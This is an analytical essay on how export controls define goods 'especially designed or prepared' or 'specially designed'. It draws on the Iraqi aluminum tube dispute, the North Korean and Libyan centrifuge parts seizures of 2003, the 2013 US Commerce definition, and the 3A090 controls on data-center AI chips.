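Much of the argument about Iraq's intention depended on the claim that the tubes were suited only to centrifuges. An analyst can infer a tube's purpose from the tube itself if it has only one plausible use, but if another use fits better, the analyst needs evidence about the buyer, and the CIA had very little. A British government dossier published that September linked the aluminum to centrifuges but was more candid, acknowledging that there was "no definitive intelligence" that Iraq wanted it for a nuclear program.

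The agencies each had a vote on their joint assessment, which made matters worse because several with no expertise in centrifuges could outvote the department that had developed American ones. Albright notes that the Joint Atomic Energy Intelligence Committee, a standing group of technical specialists, never evaluated the tubes. In February 2003 Powell told the Security Council that "most US experts" thought the tubes were for centrifuges. That was roughly true of the agencies' votes, but most of the centrifuge specialists who had studied the tubes disagreed.

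### How the inspectors settled the question

IAEA inspectors returned to Iraq in late November 2002, after almost four years away. In early January 2003, the IAEA told the Security Council that the tubes appeared consistent with Iraq's account that they were for copying 81-millimeter rockets. The agency added that Iraq could modify the tubes for centrifuges, but that they were "not directly suitable" for that use. It repeated the finding in its report of 27 January and said it was still investigating.

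The inspectors started with the old stock, visiting the places where Iraq made and stored the rockets and sampling the tubes. Tests confirmed that the tubes from the 1980s were 7075-T6, as Iraq had declared. Of the 160,000 it had imported, Iraq had salvaged about 20,000 and made some 13,000 into rockets, according to the IAEA. Its supply was running out, which explained why it was looking for more. The old tubes were especially good evidence because Iraq had bought and declared them years before anyone accused it of wanting the new ones for centrifuges.

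The old stock explained the dimensions but not the tighter tolerances, so the inspectors turned to the design records. Iraq gave them drawings, purchasing records and minutes of committee meetings, and the inspectors found other papers during unannounced visits. They identified five versions of the same order. When an engineer had asked the ministry to approve a change in tolerance, the inspectors could find a matching change in a later request to suppliers. These records would have been much harder to forge than a single convincing drawing, because they also had to match faxes that foreign companies already held.

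They also interviewed the engineer who had set the tolerances. He said that a rocket had stuck in its launcher and exploded during a test, and that he wanted straighter, more uniform casings to prevent this and improve accuracy. Iraq already had the other rocket parts, so he could not easily change the rest of the design. He was not responsible for the overall cost, which may explain why he asked for so much precision.

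On 7 March 2003, IAEA Director General Mohamed ElBaradei reported in *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq* that extensive investigation had found no evidence that Iraq intended the tubes for anything except rockets. Centrifuge manufacturing experts from the United States, Germany, the Netherlands and Britain had concluded that the purchases were "not likely" to be related to centrifuges. They also thought it highly unlikely that Iraq could have managed the redesign needed to use the tubes in centrifuges. ElBaradei said the agency would keep investigating, but the invasion began less than two weeks later.

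The interviews were the weakest part of this evidence. Iraqi scientists at first refused to meet inspectors without an official present, and later insisted on recording the meetings. In the ten days before 7 March, the IAEA held only two interviews without an escort or a recording. An engineer living under Saddam Hussein could hardly have admitted to a secret centrifuge program, so the inspectors were right to give more weight to the old metal and matching documents.

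### After the invasion

After Saddam lost power, American investigators could question the same people. Mahdi Obeidi, who had led the centrifuge program before 1991, handed over about 200 drawings and several centrifuge parts that he had hidden from inspectors for 12 years. Having given these up, he had little reason to lie about the tubes. He told Albright that he would have returned to Iraq's proven designs and that aluminum rotors would have required too many centrifuges. Jafar Dhia Jafar, the former head of the nuclear weapons program, told the Iraq Survey Group that rockets would have been a poor cover story because Iraq had trouble importing anything.

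The Iraq Survey Group concluded that rocket production best explained Iraq's interest in the tubes, and it found no program to design a centrifuge with an 81-millimeter aluminum rotor. But it also found that some of the paperwork that had helped to clear Iraq was unreliable. On 6 March 2003, the day before ElBaradei spoke, Iraqi officials wrote to the IAEA that rockets made from the old tubes met the tighter specifications of 2000. A captured quality-control document contradicted them.

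The investigators also learned that Iraq did not need such precise tubes. An Iraqi factory began making less precise ones in 2002, and the army approved a design with looser specifications in January 2003 after successful test flights. Iraq nevertheless kept trying to buy the precise version abroad, which could reasonably have led a CIA analyst to doubt that the tubes were only for rockets. The Iraq Survey Group attributed these attempts to bureaucratic momentum, limited domestic production and the pressure of the coming war. It judged that the inconsistencies were not enough to show a nuclear purpose.

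In July 2004 the U.S. Senate's intelligence committee reached the firmer conclusion that the information available before the war had pointed to conventional rockets, according to the Arms Control Association's *Senate Panel Blasts Pre-War Intelligence*. The committee was especially critical of the CIA's analysis of the tubes' dimensions. In March 2005 a presidential commission agreed that the agencies had been wrong and blamed poor technical analysis by people who had not learned enough about the relevant weapons.

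That criticism also applied to the rocket specialists. The National Intelligence Estimate had relied on the Army's National Ground Intelligence Center to judge that the tubes were highly unlikely to be rocket casings. The center's Iraq analyst later told Senate investigators that he had not known the Medusa's materials or specifications at the time.

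## Tubes for North Korea and machined parts for Libya, 2003

In 2003 governments stopped two other shipments of aluminum goods that they suspected were for centrifuges. In April they seized 214 tubes bound for North Korea from a French freighter in the Egyptian port of Damietta. In October they found five containers of machined parts for Libya in a search at the Italian port of Taranto. They were right about Libya, which gave up its nuclear weapons program that year. North Korea also turned out to have a centrifuge plant, but the tubes' link to it is less certain.

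### The tubes from Germany

Hans-Werner Truppel, the head of a German company called Optronic, went on trial in Stuttgart in October 2003, accused of exporting tubes without a permit. The tubes were British-made, and German authorities believed a North Korean state company had ordered them, according to OODA Loop (2003). DW's *Trial of Nuke Tube Businessman Begins* (2003) reports that the German secret service had tipped off the French authorities about the cargo. Two employees of a Hamburg shipping firm were on trial with Truppel because they had declared that the tubes were for the Chinese aeronautics industry, which prosecutors called a pretext.

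His lawyers argued that officials had entrapped him by approving the shipment at first and objecting only later. The court dismissed the argument at once. But if the officials did approve it at first, the paperwork for aluminum tubes and a Chinese aircraft customer cannot have looked alarming.

The seized tubes were part of a larger order. A news report quoted in Prairie Pundit's *North Korea's intentions demonstrated by their attempted purchases* (2003) put the order at up to 2,000 tubes, enough for as many as 3,500 centrifuges. The Japanese newspaper Asahi Shimbun put it at 200 tons, according to AFP's *NKorea Obtains Aluminium Pipes From Russia For Uranium Program* (2005). Hui Zhang's *Assessing North Korea's Uranium Enrichment Capabilities*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, put the blocked shipment at 22 tons. These figures are consistent, because if 214 tubes weighed 22 tons,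 each weighed about 100 kilograms, and 2,000 would weigh about 200 tons.

One of Iraq's tubes weighed about 2 kilograms, so the tubes for North Korea were far too heavy to be rotors. Their weight was closer to that of the stock from which a workshop makes outer casings. The workshop in the Libyan case bought tubes 2,300 millimeters long, with an outer diameter of 212 millimeters and an inner diameter of 168, according to a delivery note in the Institute for Science and International Security's *A Selection of Internal Bikar Metal Asia Invoices, Delivery Notices, and Facsimiles*. A tube of that size weighs about 80 kilograms, and the workshop made two casings from each. The casings were for the P-2, a Pakistani copy of the G-2, a German centrifuge that Urenco used. The weight of Truppel's tubes suggests a similar use, but it does not prove that they had the right diameter.

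### The casing entry

The trigger list covers EDP housings for a centrifuge's rotor assembly. The text the IAEA circulated in 2025 describes a rigid cylinder with walls up to 30 millimeters thick, one or more flanges for mounting, and precisely machined ends that locate the bearings. The ends must be parallel to each other and square to the cylinder's axis to within 0.05 degrees, which allows an error of less than 0.2 millimeters across a housing 200 millimeters wide. The entry sets no limits on diameter, strength or material.

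Truppel's tubes probably did not fit this description. Making 3,500 casings from 2,000 tubes would have meant cutting most of the tubes, so those could not yet have had finished ends. The tubes were material for casings, and only the order showed their intended use.

The dual-use list would have covered the tubes if their alloy could reach a strength of 0.46 gigapascals. Zhang calls them "high-strength", but a casing does not need an alloy that strong. The Libyan casings were made of alloy 6061, which usually reaches only about 0.3 gigapascals. Buyers can therefore stay below the dual-use threshold without giving up anything useful if they want material for casings, but not if they want it for rotors.

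### What North Korea built

North Korea had also bought 150 tons of aluminum tubes from a Russian trader. American officials cited such purchases as evidence of an enrichment program, which made people nervous after Iraq. Omestad's *For Those Pesky Aluminum Tubes, It's Deja Vu All Over Again* reported in 2007 that officials were backing away from their earlier certainty. David Albright pointed out that American intelligence had assessed Iraq and North Korea at about the same time.

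According to Fox News' *North Korean Tubes Found to Be Contaminated With Uranium Traces*, North Korea gave the familiar explanation that the tubes were for a conventional weapon, in this case artillery, and gave the United States a sample to support this. American scientists found traces of enriched uranium on it. But Kessler, in *Uranium found on North Korean tubes*, noted that the traces could have come from Pakistani equipment stored or handled nearby, since Pakistan had supplied North Korea with sample centrifuges.

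The physicist James Acton explained in Arms Control Wonk's *Analyzing NORK U* (2008) that a laboratory could check this by isolating single particles and comparing their mix of isotopes with that of particles from Pakistani machines. Acton guessed that American scientists had found a match, which would suggest that North Korea had never run a centrifuge successfully. A match would not prove this, because the North Koreans had chosen what to hand over.

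American experts who saw the Russian tubes confirmed that, as of 2008, North Korea had not used them for centrifuges. In June 2009 Zhang concluded that there was no convincing evidence of a large centrifuge plant, which was a fair reading of the public information at the time.

Seventeen months later, North Korean officials showed one to the American nuclear scientist Siegfried Hecker. *A Return Trip to North Korea's Yongbyon Nuclear Complex* (Hecker, 2010) describes a hall of what his hosts said were 2,000 centrifuges, in smooth aluminum casings about 20 centimeters across. The chief process engineer said the casings were an aluminum alloy and the rotors were alloys containing iron. Hecker concluded that the machines were most likely P-2s, whose rotors are typically made of maraging steel.

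Several facts support the suspicion about Truppel's tubes. North Korea did build centrifuges, and it had received about two dozen P-1 and P-2 machines from Pakistan to learn from. The casings were aluminum and had roughly the same diameter as the Libyan ones. *North Korea's Long Path to Uranium Enrichment Capacity* (Heinonen 2020) cites Albright's estimate that North Korea's purchases around 2002 and 2003 could have supplied 8,000 to 12,000 P-2-type machines.

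The fit is not perfect, because Hecker estimated the machines' height at 1.82 meters and half of one of the Libyan workshop's tubes is only 1.15 meters long. However, he was looking down from an observation deck and may have included fittings above or below the casing. Analysts also disagree about whether more recent machines match the ones he saw. 38 North's *First Look at North Korea’s Uranium Enrichment Capabilities* (2024) says that centrifuges in photographs from September 2024 are not the P-2 equivalents Hecker saw. VERTIC's *Understanding North Korean Uranium Enrichment* finds machines in the photographs of 2024 and 2025 outwardly consistent with both the G-2 and Hecker's description.

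The unused Russian tubes are a bigger difficulty, because they show that a country with a real centrifuge program can still leave suspicious tubes in storage. North Korea may have bought casing material years before it could make enough rotors, or it may have wanted some of the tubes for something else. The plant at Yongbyon makes the inference about Truppel's shipment likely but not certain.

### The parts for Libya

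There was much less doubt about the Libyan shipment. American and British intelligence learned that a German-owned ship, the BBC China, would carry centrifuge parts from the Persian Gulf to Libya. German authorities contacted the owner, and an American warship escorted the ship to port, according to DW's *German Ship Seized with Uranium-Making Parts for Libya*.

The parts were in wooden boxes with the logo of Scomi Precision Engineering, or SCOPE, a Malaysian company with about 30 permanent staff. The Malaysian police's *Press Release by Inspector General of Police in Relation to Investigation* (2004) lists nine kinds of aluminum part from the ship, including 2,208 casings, 2,208 crash rings, 2,208 molecular pumps and 4,525 flanges, slightly more than two for each casing. A molecular pump is a grooved sleeve around the rotor that helps maintain the vacuum, and it has its own entry on the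 trigger list.

B.S.A. Tahir, a Dubai businessman who worked with Abdul Qadeer Khan, had brought SCOPE the order, worth about 13 million ringgit ($3.4 million). Tahir presented it as work for the petroleum and gas industry, and the staff believed the parts were going to Dubai for that purpose. SCOPE sent all four shipments to Dubai between December 2002 and August 2003.

The drawings came through Urs Tinner, a Swiss engineer whose father had dealt with Khan since the 1980s. Tahir placed him at the factory as a consultant in April 2002. Tinner took back each drawing once the workshop had finished the part, saying he was protecting trade secrets, and erased the copies on the company's computer. When he left in October 2003, he reportedly took the computer's hard disk and his personnel file.

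Malaysian nuclear experts who saw photographs of the parts could not confirm what they were for. "These parts could easily be fitted into many industrial or home components," the licensing board wrote. It added that nobody could determine their use without seeing much more of the assembly.

The police had some reason to prefer an innocent explanation. According to the Taipei Times (2004), the prime minister's son was SCOPE's majority shareholder. Dawn's *Malaysia to investigate N-related supply* (2004) reported that the prime minister had already called the parts "generic". Still, the experts' difficulty is believable, because an isolated flange looks like any other flange and oil companies also use precisely machined aluminum.

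### Evidence that Iraq's tubes lacked

The parts on the BBC China were for a known centrifuge, the P-2, so an investigator could check a casing's bearing seats, flanges and grooves against a drawing. With Iraq's tubes, the CIA had to imagine the centrifuge that Iraq would build. The tubes had only a few dimensions to compare, and those matched a rocket better than a centrifuge.

The parts also had to fit one another. A water company might want 2,208 aluminum cylinders, but it would have no obvious reason to want the same number of grooved sleeves and crash rings to go with them. Equal counts are stronger evidence than a large count alone, which in Iraq's case was equally consistent with an army's needs. The part numbers on the police list run from 4 to 77, which suggests that the parts came from a longer list for a single machine.

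The police pointed out that the rotors were missing, and SCOPE did not know how to make them. This limited what Libya could do with the shipment, but the casings were just as suitable for a P-2. Tahir also told the police that Libya had asked Khan for centrifuges in 1997, so investigators had evidence of a customer's request as well as the goods.

Comparing a suspicious object with a known design can also rule it out as a centrifuge part. When North Korean state media showed Kim Jong Il looking at aluminum tubes, experts asked whether they were for centrifuges. 38 North's *Happiness is a Warm CNC Machine Tool* (2013) found that the tubes were too long for their diameter to match the centrifuge casings. Their proportions were closer to those of rotors, but other details did not match.

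Equipment with no distinctive shape is harder to stop. Tahir claimed that a Turkish supplier's aluminum castings and dynamo were also on the BBC China and went on to Libya. He said electrical cabinets and voltage regulators for Libya followed two weeks later. If he was telling the truth, the inspectors seized the parts that looked like centrifuge components and let through other goods that could have helped Libya make or run a centrifuge.

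### Whose intention counts

SCOPE's staff said they thought they were making parts for oil and gas equipment. If EDP depended on what the maker believed, their casings would not have qualified, and Tinner could have kept thousands of centrifuge parts off the trigger list by lying to the workshop. The treaty phrase does not say who must do the designing or preparing, and it makes more sense to judge the purpose by the design the workshop followed. Engineers had designed that casing to hold a centrifuge rotor, and its purpose did not change when a Malaysian lathe operator made another copy.

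The treaty's test covers civil enrichment too, so it does not help SCOPE's case that the original engineers were working on a centrifuge for making reactor fuel. Libya's plans for the casings are also irrelevant under a design test.

An earlier case in Stuttgart involved similar reasoning. Ernst Piffl's company, Team, had sold Pakistan thousands of small aluminum tubes, and in 1998 the court sentenced him to three and a half years in prison. According to exportcontrols.info's *Team GmbH and Ernest Piffl*, the tubes were unfinished centrifuge scoops. Piffl argued that straight, unfinished tubes were not on the German control list and said he had thought the tubes were "preformed parts for writing instruments".

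The court rejected both arguments. A note extended the German list to unnamed parts that were "specifically designed for these products" and could "only be used in such", and the tubes could easily be bent into scoops. A centrifuge expert testified that the design was for a scoop, probably for the G-2, and Piffl possessed classified centrifuge drawings. The court also found that Piffl should have realized the parts might have a nuclear use, partly because he had long known Khan.

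The court thus kept the status of the goods separate from the guilt of the seller. By the same reasoning, SCOPE's casings were centrifuge parts whatever its managers believed, but those beliefs would matter in a criminal case against them. This is fairer than calling the casings ordinary goods on the ground that the workshop had been deceived. In practice, though, a company that does not know it is making a controlled part will not apply for a license.

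The Malaysian police argued that the NPT does not control equipment such as centrifuge components, and that the seized parts did not make up a complete centrifuge. But Article III.2 of the treaty expressly covers equipment, and the suppliers' list names casings and molecular pumps separately, so parts can be covered without a complete centrifuge. The police had a stronger case under domestic law, because Malaysia's atomic energy act had no provision for controlling the parts.

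The raw material is a harder case. SCOPE bought 300 metric tons of aluminum tubes and bars from the Singapore subsidiary of a German company, and the police said none of it was controlled. At some point between delivery and the finished casing, the metal became EDP. The German rule for Piffl's scoops would not easily cover a plain tube 212 millimeters across, because such a tube has many other uses.

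The buyer's intention was the one that mattered for Truppel's tubes. The British manufacturer may have made them to order without knowing what they were for, just as Kam Kiu did for Iraq. If a North Korean engineer chose the dimensions to suit a centrifuge casing, the tubes were arguably "prepared" for one before they left the factory. But that reading turns a design test into an inquiry about a foreign customer, and this customer had either told the shippers that it built aircraft in China or let them say so.

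## The US definition of "specially designed", 2013

American officials have long had similar trouble with "specially designed", a phrase that appears throughout the Commerce Department's list of goods that need an export license. In 2013 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) adopted a definition that relies largely on company records and on products already in production. BIS wanted to keep a purpose test without having to guess what a designer had in mind.

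### A control panel for India

A criminal case had shown how little people agreed on what "specially designed" meant. In April 1988 an American company, Fiber Materials, shipped the Indian government a hot isostatic press, which compresses material from all sides at high temperature and can make carbon suitable for ballistic missile parts. Presses with a cavity at least 5 inches across needed a license, and so did any "specially designed" controls for them. This press had a 4.9-inch cavity and two heating zones, but its control panel could run five. Three years later the company's engineers connected the panel to a larger press from Switzerland.

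In *United States v. Lachman*, an appeals court opinion, Dyk (2004) points out that the 1988 list used "specially designed" to describe controlled goods in more than 100 places without defining it. Prosecutors argued that the phrase covered any panel designed so that it could run a large press, while the defendants argued that it covered only a panel designed solely for that purpose.

A jury convicted the defendants, but the trial judge overturned the verdict. In *United States v. Lachman*, Woodlock (2003) called their conduct "reprehensible" but found that officials had used competing definitions, so exporters could not be sure what the law prohibited. Parts of one Commerce official's testimony suggested that the ability to run a large press was enough, while his supervisor thought the manufacturer's intention was central. The defendants also had minutes from a 1975 meeting of COCOM, the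 committee through which Western allies restricted exports to the Communist bloc. At that meeting, the American delegation said the phrase meant equipment "used solely for a particular purpose". The appeals court reversed the acquittal in 2004 and held that the wording was not unconstitutionally vague.

Exporters also disagreed about what the phrase meant, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (2013), the final rule that introduced the definition. Some companies applied a narrow definition meant for missile technology to everything they sold. Others treated a part as specially designed if they had changed it even slightly for a controlled product. Companies with similar goods therefore competed on unequal terms, the same problem that had brought the Zangger Committee together in 1971.

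### The catch

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first proposed a definition in July 2011 and tried to leave out design intent. Its revised proposal, *"Specially Designed" Definition* (2012), repeats the original aim that nobody should have to "investigate and divine the intentions of the original designer". But commenters had pointed out that, without design intent, a general-purpose part could become specially designed just because the first product to use it was a controlled one. BIS therefore brought back some consideration of intent, as a way for exporters to remove a part from control. The definition took effect on 15 October 2013, and the text in force in August 2026 has the same structure.

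The Bureau of Industry and Security calls its approach "catch and release". A broad opening paragraph catches items, and a list of exceptions releases some of them. Under paragraph (a)(1) of the current text, an item is specially designed if its development gave it properties "peculiarly responsible" for achieving or exceeding the performance or functions in a list entry. One entry covers equipment specially designed to set off explosives electrically. A transmitter with a long range, advanced coding and signals specific to blasting caps qualifies. A garage door opener also sends a coded signal that could set off a charge, but it does not qualify because its range is short and its coding is simple.

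Paragraph (a)(2) is much broader. It covers any part, component, accessory, attachment or software "for use in or with" a listed product, however little the item contributes to the product's performance. For example, it covers a seat cushion for a listed aircraft.

The releases apply only to the kinds of item listed in paragraph (a)(2). For a complete machine or a raw material, "peculiarly responsible" is the only test. This is a weakness, because BIS had rejected those words as the only test for parts, saying they left too much room for subjectivity. It wanted a rule that ten people with the same facts would apply the same way. Steptoe, a law firm, complains that it is often unclear which properties make a product meet the control criteria. In its later rules on AI chips, BIS used different words, "designed or marketed" for data centers.

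### One valve, two sets of records

Suppose a company makes a cabin-pressure valve for a military transport aircraft on the Commerce list. The table applies the definition to two cases. In the first, the company develops the valve only for that aircraft. In the second, it plans from the start to also sell the same valve for a civil transport aircraft. "Ordinary" products are those that are on no control list or are controlled only for anti-terrorism reasons, the lowest level of control. The civil aircraft is ordinary because it is controlled only for anti-terrorism reasons.

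| Paragraph | Condition | Military use only | Military and civil use |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a)(2) | The part is for use in or with a listed product | Caught | Caught |
| (b)(1) | An official ruling has already cleared the part | No | No |
| (b)(2) | The part is a fastener, washer, spring, wire or similar item | No | No |
| (b)(3) | The part matches one used in an ordinary product that is or was in production | No | Not yet |
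| (b)(4) | The company developed the part for both controlled and ordinary products | No | Yes |
| (b)(5) | The company developed the part for general use, with no particular product or type of product in mind | No | No |
| (b)(6) | The company developed the part only for ordinary products, at least some of them unlisted | No | No |
| Result | | Specially designed | Released |

The two valves could be physically identical but treated differently, because paragraphs (b)(4) to (b)(6) require documents from the time of development that together support the company's claim. These can include design concepts, marketing plans, patent declarations or contracts. For the mixed-use valve, a design brief and a marketing plan that both name the civil aircraft would probably be enough, and the company must keep them. A letter written after a customs officer asks about the valve would not help. Without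 records from the time of development, the valve stays controlled even if the company is telling the truth.

The company also cannot gain a release by avoiding awkward facts. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Specially Designed Decision Tool Glossary*, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials may infer it from a person's willful avoidance of the facts. A company that refuses to ask why an air force is paying for its valve cannot safely call the valve general-purpose.

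If a civil aircraft maker later puts the military-only valve into an aircraft in production, paragraph (b)(3) releases the valve from control, whatever its history. The exporter then needs evidence about the civil product and the valve's performance, but no design file. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Specially Designed FAQs* (2014) illustrates the limits of this release with a fuel pump from a civil aircraft. The release still applies if a manufacturer reshapes the pump to fit a military aircraft, but not if it also uses stronger materials so that the pump works at higher pressure.

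A part that is not "specially designed" may still need a license because of its measured properties. Entry 2A226 covers valves with a nominal size of at least 5 millimeters and a bellows seal that are made entirely of, or lined with, aluminum, nickel or certain of their alloys. A cabin valve that fits this description is covered regardless of how its maker planned to market it.

### The 2012 comments

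BIS received 31 comments on the 2012 proposal. Most commenters thought it a significant improvement on the first version, but many found it too complex. One critic was ION Geophysical, which makes seismic equipment for oil and gas exploration. Its export compliance director argued in *ION Comments on "Specially Designed" Definition* that the words "as a result of 'development'" were just another way of saying design intent.

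BIS kept those words for complete products but dropped them for parts. The draft had covered parts that a controlled product needed "to function as designed", and commenters asked whether a military vehicle needed airbags or antilock brakes to do so. The final wording, "for use in or with", covers both. It makes the rule easier to apply but catches more parts, so exporters depend more on the releases.

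Some commenters wanted the phrase to mean exclusive use and cited the COCOM minutes from 1975. BIS replied that COCOM had ceased to exist in 1994 and that an exclusive-use test would not protect national security. BIS also refused to limit the control to technically sophisticated parts, because a simple part can be essential to keeping a sophisticated machine running. This is a good reason for a broad catch, although it would also justify controlling many bolts.

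Commenters complained most often that paragraph (b)(3) required a part to have exactly the same form and fit as its civil counterpart. They wanted the rule to allow minor changes. BIS would not let exporters decide which changes were minor, but it did allow changes of form made solely to fit the part into another product. Other commenters worried about parts so old that nobody knew their original purpose. BIS referred them to the same paragraph, since a truly civil part would probably have been used in a civil product by then.

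The Industrial Fasteners Institute, a trade association, supported the proposal but wanted BIS to confirm that a special size, material or coating would not make a fastener specially designed. The institute accepted an exception for fasteners that help an aircraft avoid detection. BIS went further, stating in its FAQs that the release applies whatever a fastener's material or original purpose. The government therefore has to name a sensitive fastener on a list to control it.

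ION also feared that the reform would put "higher fences" around purely commercial goods. BIS conceded that the definition might increase the number of controlled items, but thought this would mainly affect companies that had misunderstood the phrase. It also acknowledged that requiring proof of design intent was more aggressive than the rule many exporters thought was already in force. These concessions partly support ION's complaint, since a harmless part can be controlled if its design file is lost.

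### The missile regime's definition

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), a group of governments that restricts missile exports, adopted a much narrower definition in 1991. Under this definition, equipment is specially designed for a missile only if it "has no other function or use", and a manufacturing machine is specially designed for one type of component only if it cannot make other types.

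The regime can define "specially designed" this narrowly because it has broader phrases for other entries. Equipment "designed or modified" for a missile must have properties that suit it to that job but may have other uses. The regime's example is a titanium-coated pump that was designed for a missile but also works with corrosive fluids other than propellants. The broadest phrases, "usable in" and "capable of", cover equipment that is suitable for the purpose, even if nobody adapted it. When the members narrowed "specially designed" in 1991, they changed the wording of an entry on equipment for making rocket nozzles to "designed or modified". A Commerce official told the Lachman court that this kept the entry's original scope.

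BIS considered its definition of "specially designed" "not inconsistent" with the MTCR's, and it applies its own definition to missile entries too. ION Geophysical rightly objected that BIS could not match both the MTCR and the Lachman ruling, because the two conflicted. BIS's definition covers a missile part that also fits a listed aircraft, but the MTCR's does not, because the part has another use. BIS excludes all bolts, even though a bolt with unique properties that is useful only in a missile would meet the MTCR's test.

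### The nuclear licensing rules

The State Department uses nearly the same definition as BIS in its rules on weapons exports, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps the treaty's phrase "especially designed or prepared". The commission licenses exports of reactors, enrichment plants and their main parts under 10 CFR Part 110. It lists some reactor equipment by name, including pressure vessels, primary coolant pumps and control rods. For parts of an enrichment plant, officials have to judge whether an item is EDP without a set of automatic releases. They can therefore consider a change that a user makes long after production, as with the Department of Energy's modified valve.

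A release like paragraph (b)(3) would be risky for centrifuge parts. If a loudspeaker company already used an identical ring magnet, the release would apply to all 5,000 magnets ordered by an enrichment laboratory. A more precisely aligned magnet would probably remain controlled, but only until an ordinary product used the same magnet.

### What the bright line lets through

BIS's definition makes many decisions easier because a company can usually classify a part from its own files and from products on sale, and an official can check the answer without interviewing an engineer. It also favors control by default because the exporter has to prove that a release applies. The false letter about car parts in the Iraqi case would not have helped prove this, since it described what a customer planned to do with the tubes, not how anyone had developed them.

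However, a release can free a part that is still useful for the controlled purpose. In the 2012 proposal, BIS gives the example of a 1980s radiator designed for large military transport vehicles. After its price falls, a manufacturer uses it in a fire truck that enters production in 2010. The radiator is then no longer specially designed, although it still fits the military vehicles. BIS answers that the government should list by name any part important enough to control regardless of its civil uses. That requires officials to recognize the part's importance in advance, which suppliers failed to do with inverters in the 1970s.

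The panel that Fiber Materials sent to India is a harder case. It was for use with a listed press, so paragraph (a)(2) would catch it. But the company had also developed it to run the 4.9-inch press, which needed no license. On the day the parties changed the contract to the smaller press, the company's president signed a letter promising "added capacity" for a larger one. The letter was evidence against the defendants at trial, but under paragraph (b)(4) it would help show that they had developed the panel for both presses. The panel would then probably escape control if the small press still counted as an ordinary product.

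Prosecutors could reply that the small press was a pretext and that the records as a whole pointed to the large one. They would then be arguing about the company's intent. Otherwise the government would have to rely on its separate end-use controls.

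## AI chips "designed or marketed" for data centers

The Commerce Department's entry for advanced chips, 3A090, combines measured performance with a test of whether a chip is "designed or marketed for use in datacenters". This purpose test is shorter than the "specially designed" test, a phrase the entry does not use. Data centers house the networked computers on which companies train and run large AI models. The entry controls the most powerful chips regardless of what their makers intended and does not control the weakest. The purpose test determines whether many of the chips in between are controlled.

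### The performance formula

BIS rates a chip by its total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, added up over all the processing units on the chip

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third, and AI models consist mostly of such steps. The industry counts the multiplication and the addition separately, so makers' data sheets usually list 2 × MacTOPS. Bit length is the number of binary digits in the numbers being multiplied. Chips work faster on shorter numbers, and multiplying by the bit length roughly cancels out that gain. For example, a chip reaches a TPP of 4,800 with either 600 trillion operations a second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16. If a chip scores differently at different bit lengths, the highest score counts.

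Chipmakers also advertise a faster "sparse" rate, for calculations in which the chip can skip zeros. BIS ignores this rate, so the calculations below halve Nvidia's sparse figures. Nvidia lists the H100, a data-center chip, at 3,958 trillion sparse operations a second at 8 bits. Half of that is 1,979 trillion, and 1,979 × 8 gives a TPP of 15,832. Nvidia lists the GeForce RTX 5090, a gaming card, at 3,352 trillion sparse operations a second at 4 bits. Half of that is 1,676 trillion, and 1,676 × 4 gives a TPP of 6,704.

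The second measure, performance density, is TPP divided by the chip's silicon area in square millimeters. The H100 has 814 square millimeters of silicon and a density of 19.4, while the RTX 5090 has about 750 square millimeters and a density of 8.9.

3A090, as it appears in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), has two tiers. The upper tier covers chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. The lower tier covers chips with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6 but below 5.92, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2 but below 5.92. A note exempts any chip with a TPP below 4,800 that is not designed or marketed for data centers.

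The table applies these rules to six Nvidia products.

| Product | Sold for | TPP | Density | Status under 3A090 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | Data centers | 15,832 | 19.4 | Upper tier |
| L4 | Data centers | 1,940 | 6.6 | Upper tier |
| H20 | Data centers | 2,368 | 2.9 | Below both tiers |
| RTX 5090 | Gaming | 6,704 | 8.9 | Upper tier, but may qualify for a license exception |
| RTX 5090 D | Gaming | 4,750 | 6.3 | Exempt |
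| RTX 4070 Ti | Gaming | 2,564 | 8.7 | Exempt |

The L4 and the RTX 4070 Ti use the same Nvidia processor design, and the RTX 4070 Ti is faster by BIS's measure. But an exporter needs a license to send the L4 to China and does not need one under this entry for the RTX 4070 Ti, because Nvidia designed and marketed the L4 for data centers and the RTX 4070 Ti for gaming.

### The change of October 2023

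The first version of the entry, from October 2022, had no such test. It covered chips with a performance score of at least 4,800 and connections to other chips of at least 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of its leading data-center chips with slower connections. These chips fell outside the entry but remained very useful for training.

In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), BIS acknowledged that some uncontrolled chips could provide "nearly comparable AI model training capability". It dropped connection speed from the entry and added performance density to stop buyers from replacing a few large chips with many small ones. For example, about eight L4s have the same combined TPP as one H100, and all eight would be exempt without the density rule.

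The density rule is fairly expensive to evade. A maker could lower a chip's density by adding idle silicon, but BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for "Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items"* (2023) does not count memory stacks, or separate pieces of silicon made with older, flat transistors, toward the chip's area. The extra silicon therefore has to come from the same advanced production lines as the rest of the chip. The nuclear list's limits on storage tanks are similar, because a buyer who evades them also gives up something valuable.

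The lower thresholds would have covered many ordinary gaming cards, because modern graphics processors are dense and fast. BIS added the data-center note so that the lower thresholds would not "increasingly control" chips for other uses. A gaming chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more is still in the upper tier, but its exporter can apply for License Exception NAC. For a shipment to China, the exporter notifies BIS, which has 25 days to object. BIS expected about 3,000 notifications a year.

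The exception works better for sales to a known customer than for retail sales, because each notification can name only one end user and a distributor cannot be a party to it. BIS also considers the quantity and expected use, so it declined to publish a list of eligible chips. A gaming card that otherwise qualifies may still need a license if either raises concerns.

### What "marketed" adds

A chip loses the exemption if its maker designed or marketed it for data centers. Officials can avoid some of the trouble they had with "specially designed" by using the marketing condition, because a company's design files are private but it has to tell customers what a product is for. For a NAC notification, BIS asks for a data sheet or other document showing whether the chip is "designed or marketed for datacenter or consumer use".

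The condition also covers a maker that designs a chip for games and later markets it to cloud companies. The chip would then lose its exemption even if its design never changed, whereas a test based only on design would exempt it indefinitely.

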